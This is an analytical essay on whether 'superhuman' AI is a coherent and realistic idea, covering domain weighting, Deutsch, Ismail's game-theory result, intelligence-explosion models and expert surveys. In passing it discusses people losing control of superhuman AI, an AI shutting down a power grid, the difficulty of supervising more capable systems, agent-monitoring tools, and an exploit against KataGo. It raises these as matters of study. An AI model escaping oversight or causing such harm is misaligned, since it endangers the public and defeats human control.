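If w is the first domain's share of the weight, A's total is 9w + 3(1 − w) and B's is 5w + 6(1 − w). A is ahead only if 3 + 6w > 6 − w, so w must be more than 3/7, or about 43%. If B is a person, domain 1 is mathematics and domain 2 is strategic judgement, a research institute and a company looking for a chief executive could weight the domains differently and disagree about whether A is more intelligent than the person, without either being mistaken.

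Even if people agreed on the weights, the ranking could depend on how the scores are combined. With equal weights, adding puts A ahead by 12 to 11, while multiplying puts B ahead by 30 to 27, because a low score reduces a product more than a sum. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention rules with this effect, under which a system can't make up for incompetence at something important by being brilliant at something else.

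C beats B whether we add or multiply the scores, and whatever the weights are. Dominance therefore gives "superhuman" a coherent meaning without requiring us to decide which domains matter more. But a single trivial domain can prevent dominance. If we include the ability to remember where acorns are, and B scores 3 and C scores 2, then C no longer dominates B, although it is as good as before at mathematics and strategy. By the same standard, people aren't more intelligent than squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are.

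Dominance also gets harder to achieve as the list of domains gets longer. If a system has a 99% chance of being ahead in any given domain, and its results in different domains are independent, it has about a 37% chance of being ahead in all of 100 domains and about a 0.004% chance of being ahead in all of 1,000. Actual abilities tend to be correlated, as the general factor shows, so the chance wouldn't fall this quickly. But a sceptic could keep dividing domains until people were ahead in one of them.

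A compromise is to allow any weights within reasonable limits. With acorns on the list, C's lead over B is 4 times the weight of mathematics, plus the weight of strategy, minus the weight of acorns. C is therefore ahead whenever acorns get less than half the total weight, and nobody would give them that much.

### Vague, but not meaningless

Ordinary language works in roughly this way, according to D'Ambrosio and Hedden's *Multidimensional Adjectives* (2023). Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on their hearts, their muscles and much else. We use "healthier" without much trouble, even though nobody has an official formula for combining these dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that such words are usually vague, because several ways of combining the dimensions are acceptable. A comparison is definitely true if it holds under all of them, and if it holds under only some, there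 is no definite answer.

On this view, if the reasonable weights for mathematics run from 50% to 80%, A is definitely more intelligent than B. If they run from 30% to 60%, there is no definite answer. C is definitely more intelligent than B in both cases. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that people normally mean dominance when they call one thing healthier or more athletic than another, because so few pairs could then be compared.

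Probably no one has both extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so we may not mind if our way of combining the two doesn't tell us how intelligent such a person would be. But AI systems often have abilities this uneven. The word "intelligent" can therefore work well enough for comparing people and still leave many comparisons between people and machines undecided.

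One might hope to avoid weights by letting the domains vote. Suppose that three systems, X, Y and Z, rank as follows:

| Domain | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | X | Y | Z |
| Persuasion | Y | Z | X |
| Planning | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y in two domains out of three, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two, so the vote gives no overall order. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more systems and a finite number of domains, no rule that uses only rankings can always produce a consistent order and also meet a few modest conditions. One condition is that a system ahead of another in every domain must rank above it overall, and another is that no single domain may determine the whole order. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the best solution is to use how far ahead a system is in each domain, not just whether it is ahead. That again requires weights,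 because someone has to decide how much of a lead in mathematics is worth a given lead in persuasion.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* explores a different solution, which treats the environments in which an agent could act as voters on which of two agents is more intelligent. Arrow's result doesn't apply if there are infinitely many voters. Mathematicians have proved that fair voting rules exist in that case, but also that nobody can write down a specific example of one. The paper also shows why a single environment isn't enough to compare agents' intelligence if it always responds to the same actions in the same way. Whatever score an agent gets there, a second agent could get the same score by repeating the first one's actions and ignoring everything around it.

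Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sets stricter conditions for comparing intelligence. It argues that comparing how efficiently two systems learn is fair only if they can learn the same range of tasks, reach the same level of skill and start with comparable knowledge. A person and a language model generally don't meet these conditions, but it could still make sense to say that the model answers chemistry questions better than chemists do. Objections to calling a model more intelligent than humans therefore may not apply to calling it superhuman at a stated task.

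### "Virtually all domains of interest"

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence handles trivial domains fairly well. The phrase "of interest" lets us exclude domains such as finding acorns, and "virtually all" means that an oversight or two in choosing the domains won't matter. "Greatly exceeds" also helps, because a large lead is less likely to depend on exactly how someone measures it.

The weights are harder to avoid. Someone has to decide which domains are of interest, and counting domains to see whether machines lead in "virtually all" of them in effect gives each one the same weight. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes a case in which, for every activity where machines dominate people, there is another where people dominate machines, and suggests that their general intelligence would then level out on the whole. This is right only if the activities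 matter equally. If machines led in chess and people led in running governments, few would consider the two equal overall.

The exceptions that "virtually all" permits could also be important. A system far ahead of people in 99 domains out of 100 would presumably count as superintelligent, but if the hundredth were strategic judgement, a company would be unwise to put the system in charge. The definition is coherent, and it would be easy to apply to a system far ahead at everything anyone thought to list. For systems that fall short of that, a list of the exceptions would be more useful than the label "superintelligent".

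### Whether a mind could be superior in kind

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason for doubting that anything could be fundamentally more intelligent than people. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch considers two possibilities:

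- What limits us is speed or memory. In that case we can overcome the limit with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper.
- What limits us is something that no such aid could remedy. In that case part of the world has no explanation, and believing this is like believing in the supernatural.

He rejects the second possibility and concludes that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. He guesses that every true AI would be one too, and would therefore be a person.

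Deutsch's case against the second possibility assumes what it is supposed to prove. Quantum theory has an explanation even though chimpanzees can't grasp it, so something could have an explanation that another mind grasps and we can't. Deutsch would answer that people are universal and chimpanzees aren't, but that is what is in dispute. As one participant in the discussion remarks, if there is something people can't think of, they can't think of it, so a counterexample would also be hard to find.

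The first possibility is more plausible, and Deutsch has a serious argument for it. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he explains that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could imitate anything that physical objects do. Hassabis and Musk made a similar argument about the brain. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have very limited time and memory, and their reply applies to Deutsch's argument too. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes the same objection to Deutsch, and so does Kelly, although he agrees with Deutsch in doubting that machines will be superhuman. Deutsch's view also implies that all people are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know, which is hard to believe.

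The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude shows that a difference in quantity alone can make an argument too long for any one person to follow. Each of its 17 million lines follows from definitions and earlier lines by rules that a trained person could check. At one minute a line and 2,000 hours a year, reading it would take one person about 140 years. A team of 140 could read it in one year, but each member would read only a small part. Deutsch could fairly reply that someone may find a much shorter proof that one person could follow.

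Following steps is also different from understanding them. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch says he could explain group theory, a branch of algebra, to his high-school self but not to his kindergarten self. The child could have learned to move the symbols around correctly, but he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and he couldn't have worked out a step again if he forgot it.

Pencil and paper don't entirely solve this problem, because a person still has to take in what is on the page. Schneider cites an estimate that people can hold only about three to seven items in working memory. If an explanation depended on seeing how fifty things fit together at once, we could write them all down but could only think about a few at a time. We might be able to group them into five larger ideas, as scientists often do, but this may not be possible for every explanation.

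According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Deutsch answers the point about speed and memory by noting that people could be given better hardware. But a claim that a system is superhuman compares it with people as they are. Garfinkel and colleagues parody this move too. They argue that no machine could ever really be taller than a human, because a person can always stand on a chair and people have climbed on each other's shoulders to a height of 12 metres.

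### Whether "super" describes only the equipment

According to a related argument, machines will outperform people, but this would not make them more intelligent. On this view, a faster processor, a larger memory and the ability to share knowledge instantly between copies are better equipment for the same mental operations. A higher kind of mind would need mental operations that we lack, and nobody has been able to describe any. Proponents add that if a machine's conclusions were impossible to explain to us even in unlimited time, we would have no reason to consider them intelligent.

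But people can often recognise a good result that they can't explain. A doctor can see that a patient has recovered without knowing how the treatment works, and Go players could see that AlphaGo was winning before they understood its moves. A long record of such successes would be a good reason to call a system intelligent, even if it couldn't explain them to us.

The line between intelligence and equipment is also hard to draw. If one student solves a problem because she can keep more of it in mind than her classmates, we don't usually say she is equally intelligent but better equipped. Psychologists include memory and speed among the abilities they test, and the ten-domain definition of AGI includes them too. It would be odd to count these as part of intelligence in people but as equipment in machines.

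Improving an existing ability can also make it possible to master new subjects. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human experts and identifies mental simulation and pattern recognition as two major parts of their thinking. It concludes that AI could improve on people substantially, and might even master subjects that are now too hard for us. Humans already have both abilities, but a scientist who could simulate a thousand times as many possibilities might still discover things that nobody else could.

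The argument is more useful as a guide to what could go wrong. A machine with ordinary judgement and extraordinary speed will probably make familiar kinds of mistakes, but faster and in greater numbers. People could study such mistakes in advance and try to prevent them, which would be much harder to do for a mind that thinks in ways we can't imagine.

### A theorem against superhuman machines

In *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), the economist Mehmet Ismail tries to settle the question with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. He considers games for two players, a person and a machine, who both see every move. They swap roles so that neither has an unfair advantage, and one outperforms the other by getting a higher expected payoff however often they play. A superhuman machine has to meet three conditions:

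- It outperforms the person in at least one game.
- The person doesn't outperform it in any game.
- Experts don't judge its play in any game to be below the human average.

The first two conditions resemble dominance, with games in place of domains. Ismail then assumes that the person can read and copy the machine's program, and so knows its strategy; that the person always chooses the best reply to that strategy; and that the machine can't predict what the person will do. He proves that if all three assumptions hold, no superhuman machine can exist.

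The proof uses the centipede game, in which the players take turns and can either stop the game or let it continue. In a version with ten turns, the payoffs could look like this:

| When the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops on turn 1 | $2 | $0 |
| Second player stops on turn 2 | $1 | $3 |
| First player stops on turn 7 | $8 | $6 |
| Second player stops on turn 8 | $7 | $9 |
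| First player stops on turn 9 | $10 | $8 |
| Second player stops on turn 10 | $9 | $11 |
| Nobody stops | $12 | $10 |

On turn 10, the second player gets $11 by stopping and $10 by continuing, so they should stop. The first player can foresee this, and should therefore stop on turn 9 and get $10 rather than continue and get $9. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so if both players follow it, the first player stops on turn 1 and gets $2, and the second gets nothing. In experiments, most people let a long game of this kind continue and earn much more.

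If the machine stops on the first turn, it does worse than ordinary people and fails the third condition. If it plans to stop later, the person reads its plan and stops one turn earlier. For example, if the plan is to stop on turn 8, the person stops on turn 7 and takes $8. The machine gets $6, so it fails the second condition. It can't avoid this by stopping earlier still, because it can't predict what the person will do. Ismail's proof also covers machines that choose partly at random.

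The mathematics does less to rule out superhuman AI than the conclusion suggests. The result depends heavily on letting the person read the machine's plans while keeping their own secret. The proof would work just as well if we replaced the machine with the best human player in the world. It also assumes that the person always finds the best reply, which no human can do. In chess, for example, nobody could work out the best reply to a leading program's whole strategy without a powerful computer.

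Ismail's way of deciding who did better is also questionable. Players in a centipede game aim to earn money, not to earn more than each other. A machine that earns $6 while the person earns $8 has done three times as well as one that stops at once and takes $2. In King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), Ismail himself says that "winning" isn't well defined in games like this.

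The third condition is also important, and Ismail acknowledges that it is partly subjective. Without it, a machine could always stop the centipede game at its first opportunity. It would earn very little, but no person could outperform it after the two swapped roles.

*Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (2024), the published version, presents the result as four assumptions that can't all be true. The fourth is that a superhuman machine exists. Such a machine is possible if any of the other three is false, that is, if people can't read its strategy, if they don't always find the best reply, or if it can predict them. Ismail's 2022 paper therefore recommends strict rules on making digital copies of human brains, and wide access to research on superhuman AI.

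The theorem does identify a real weakness. The researchers who beat KataGo worked under conditions close to Ismail's assumptions, since they could run a copy of the program as often as they liked and it couldn't predict or adapt to what they would try. Pim Niemeijer had no such access to Ataraxos, and lost badly. A government that used a superhuman AI system to negotiate would have good reason to worry that the other side had a copy.

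## Whether superhuman intelligence in every domain is a realistic prospect or a wish

The idea of a machine that exceeds people in every domain is coherent, but that doesn't make such a machine likely. Some critics say that people who expect one have little evidence for it. Others say that these people believe in it because they want it or make money from it. The two charges are independent, because how much someone wants an outcome doesn't determine how good their evidence for it is. A farmer who badly wants rain may still have excellent evidence that it will rain.

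### How much room there is above people

How far AI can exceed people at a task depends partly on how much room there is to improve on human performance, which is very large in calculation and in many games. The best chess programs, for example, already play far better than the best person and presumably still don't play perfectly.

In other domains, the problem itself limits what any mind can achieve:

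- Small errors may grow quickly, as they do in chaotic systems such as the weather. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error has grown a thousandfold, after about 20 days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times as accurate would add only another 20 days.
- There may be too many possibilities. If the only way to find the best combination of items is to check every combination, each extra item doubles the work. A computer a million times as fast can then handle only 20 more items.
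- The evidence may arrive slowly. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designer is. If one trial in ten succeeds today, perfect judgement about which drugs to test could produce ten times as many successes per trial, but no more.

There are ways around some of these limits. A delivery company needs only a good route, not the best possible one, and better simulations might replace some trials. But people already use computers for weather forecasting and drug research, so a machine probably can't outperform them in these fields by as much as it outperforms an unaided person at chess.

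Nobody knows how far AI could surpass humans in politics. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor describes finding major flaws in models meant to predict civil wars, and says that AI has limited power to predict social outcomes. These outcomes may be nearly unpredictable, or the models may have lacked the right data. The tie between bots and professionals in the Metaculus forecasting tournament is consistent with either explanation. If the professionals' forecasts are already close to the best possible, the bots' scores will level off about where they are now. If not, the bots should soon do better than the professionals.

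Persuasion is just as uncertain. Even the best speaker would have no advantage with a voter whom no argument could move, and nobody knows how many voters are like this.

### Whether progress could stop at human level

At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, base their plans for AI safety partly on a "no human ceiling" assumption, which says that AI won't stop improving at a task once it matches the most capable person. They support it with three claims:

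- AI has already passed the best people at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
- AI systems are becoming more general, so this should happen at more and more tasks.
- No principled argument says that progress must stop at human level.

The evidence for generality is stronger now than when the paper was written. The paper's best example was OpenAI's o1, which placed among the top 500 American students in a qualifying round for a mathematics olympiad. In 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

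Shah and colleagues call their evidence for the third claim "somewhat anecdotal", because they mainly looked for such an argument and found none. One possible argument is that language models learn from what people have written, and so can't become better than the writers. This fails for mathematics, where a model can also learn from attempts that a computer has checked. The argument is stronger for strategic advice, because a model's training there still depends largely on what people consider good advice.

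The assumption that human level is not a special barrier for AI does not imply that AI can surpass people at every task. In tic-tac-toe, for example, people can already play perfectly, which leaves no room for improvement. Shah and colleagues need the assumption only for planning. Supervising a system more capable than its supervisor is hard, so a developer should prepare for such a system even if it is only a serious possibility. Predicting that AI will exceed people in every domain would require much stronger evidence.

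### Chollet's and Thorstad's doubts

Two well-known sceptical arguments are about the speed of progress. François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, wrote the 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that self-improving AI is unlikely to quickly become many times more intelligent than people. Neither denies that AI could become more intelligent than people. Chollet expected "civilization as a whole" to create superhuman AI, and Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence.

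Thorstad asks for very strong evidence because some writers predict such extreme growth in intelligence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A similar model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

Both sceptics expect bottlenecks. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves, but says that improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Thorstad calculates that if nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is at most ten times as fast.

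In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast but can't run new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might then be 50 times as fast. By Thorstad's arithmetic, this means that about 2% of the work can't go any faster. Much of the disagreement is about whether that share is closer to 2% or to 10%, and nobody has measured it.

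Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many turned to building tools for monitoring agents, which fits a prediction in Narayanan's slides for the World Bank that most work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

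These results support the general point about bottlenecks. But Chollet also wrote that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, whereas at this AI company the bottleneck is now human attention. That bottleneck would matter much less if people could trust agents to work without supervision.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would have the same difficulty, because it comes from the subject and not from whoever studies it. However, better AI can also supply more researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a common model of these two effects:

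rate of improvement = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The number of chips is fixed, but more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.2, so doubling A makes it improve about 2.3 times as fast, and its percentage growth rate rises. If β is 0.9 instead, the exponent is 0.8, so doubling A makes it improve only 1.7 times as fast, and the percentage growth rate falls. Ideas can therefore become harder to find without preventing an explosion, and we can't infer λ or β for AI from figures on drug research.

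The same paper supports Thorstad's doubts about the most extreme growth. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build, starting at 12 months. Infinitely many generations would then arrive within 24 months. But if no generation can take less than a month, only five arrive in that time, and the AI is 32 times as capable as at the start. Its capability would then keep doubling every month, which is still extremely fast.

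Thorstad's last argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 rating points in chess multiply a player's odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is a reasonable candidate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, although training compute grew even faster.

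Later results have overtaken several of Chollet's premises:

- He described the AI of 2017 as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. Today's language models can write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games.
- He wrote that mathematics was not advancing much faster than in 1920. This is hard to maintain after the results of autumn 2026, at least if progress means the number of problems solved.
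- He argued that intelligence depends on a particular body, upbringing and culture. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself. This was weak evidence about the wider world, because Go has simple rules, but AI has since learned many tasks that don't.

Chollet also relied on the No Free Lunch theorem, which the computer scientist Aaronson dismissed on his blog as trivial and irrelevant to the limits of AI. Chollet's claim that science progresses only linearly despite growing resources has held up better. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that this describes recent history, but blamed bureaucracy.

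Even without an intelligence explosion, AI could surpass people in one domain after another, as programs did in chess over several decades. This seems realistic where there is plenty of room to improve on human performance and feedback is fast and reliable. Predicting it for every domain is much bolder, because that includes tasks with little room for improvement and tasks like running a company, where feedback is slow and often ambiguous.

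### Who expects it, and who profits

Some people do profit from the expectation of superhuman AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic, a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, became a public company worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders gain when other people expect AI to become far more powerful. This is a good reason not to take the company's predictions on trust, but it doesn't affect evidence that outsiders can check, such as a mathematical proof.

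It is harder to show that people believe in superhuman AI because they long for it. One version of this charge, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that experts tend to predict AI will arrive late in their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. Shah and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions that found no support for this. It did find that an unusual number of people expected AI in 15 to 25 years, and that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. The forecasters were apparently unreliable, but their predictions did not show the pattern we would expect if they were hoping for AI to save them.

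Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. They surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Answer | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
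| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| With AI, a task takes me a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The second row compares staff with US workers, and the third compares them with US adults who use AI at work. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, so they disagreed mainly about how fast it will improve.

Staff may expect more because they see new models early and get more out of them. They may also have joined an AI company because they already expected a lot, and many presumably own shares in it. The survey can't separate these explanations. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, which few people want.

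Outside experts are divided. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts who repeatedly answer questions about AI. It reports that the average member gives a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. The average member gives a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. One commenter argues that the summary misreports the answers to this question, so the exact figures may be wrong.

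Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of AI experts are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of Americans. For medical care, the figures are 84% and 44%. Experts' hopes could be influencing their forecasts, but their knowledge of the technology may also give them good reasons to be hopeful.

None of these questions is about whether AI will exceed people in every domain. A single Nobel-level discovery would require superhuman ability in one field at most. Shah and colleagues cite more relevant surveys, in which AI researchers estimated when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The date moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys, so the exact year isn't very informative.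 But these researchers evidently considered the idea realistic, and most of them didn't expect it soon.

### What Vallor and Bengio disagree about

Another objection is that "superhuman" gives a false picture of people. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes questioning Yoshua Bengio at a machine-learning conference in September 2023. Bengio, a leading AI researcher, warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI.

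Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor replies that people are more than machines for completing tasks. She argues that someone who treats playing with their child as a problem to solve efficiently is doing it wrong. In her view, being superhuman means having human qualities to a greater degree, so a cheetah isn't superhuman for outrunning us. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts more deeply than we do, and not just because he can fly.

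Bengio answered Vallor by asking whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. This misses her point, which was that current AI lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence. She doubts that the brain is a computer but considers it possible. Her objection doesn't refute Bengio's definition either, since we can say that a car is faster than a person without implying that running is all people do.

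Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman" could be right even if the danger Bengio describes is real. An AI system doesn't need feelings to shut down a power grid, so its lack of them should not reassure anyone. Bengio could give the same warnings without the word by describing what a system might do and why people might fail to stop it. Vallor agrees with him that it is dangerous to put powerful but unreliable AI in charge of infrastructure and weapons.

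Avoiding the word "superhuman" might even make people safer. Officials who hear that a system is superhuman may let it choose their goals as well as how to pursue them, although most of the evidence for its superiority comes from tasks in which someone else set the goal.

Vallor's point also implies that a prediction about "every domain" can cover only activities with some standard of better and worse. Friendship is not a contest with a best possible score, so it makes little sense to say that AI is better or worse at it than people.

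### Whether sceptics move the standard

People who expect superhuman AI often accuse sceptics of changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, cited in Scientific American, has argued that people do this to preserve humanity's distinction. When a machine acquires an ability that once seemed uniquely human, they start calling it merely mechanical.

Deep Blue gave people a good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of broad intelligence, so that change of standard was mostly fair. Denying that computers play chess better than people would be an unfair change, but hardly anyone denies it.

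The Turing test is a harder case. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. The judge can ask about anything, so the test isn't limited to one skill, as chess is. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, and it was the best-known test of machine intelligence for decades. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, but the news attracted little attention.

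There are still good reasons to doubt the test. It rewards imitation, so a machine that is much faster than people at arithmetic has to hide its speed to pass. Some philosophers rejected the test long before any machine passed it, so they haven't changed their standard. The accusation of changing standards is fair only against people who accepted the test until a machine passed it and can't say what they have learned since.

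People who build AI can also change the standard. Vallor accuses OpenAI of changing the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which once meant equality with the human mind. OpenAI's charter requires only that systems "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A great deal of money can depend on such definitions. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI reached AGI, and an expert panel would have to verify any announcement that it had.

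Sceptics can protect themselves by stating their standard in advance. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and made a similar prediction about persuasion. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. The Metaculus results don't show that the forecasting prediction is false, because the bots have matched the professionals but not beaten them. If the bots take a clear and lasting lead on geopolitical questions, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong by their own standard.
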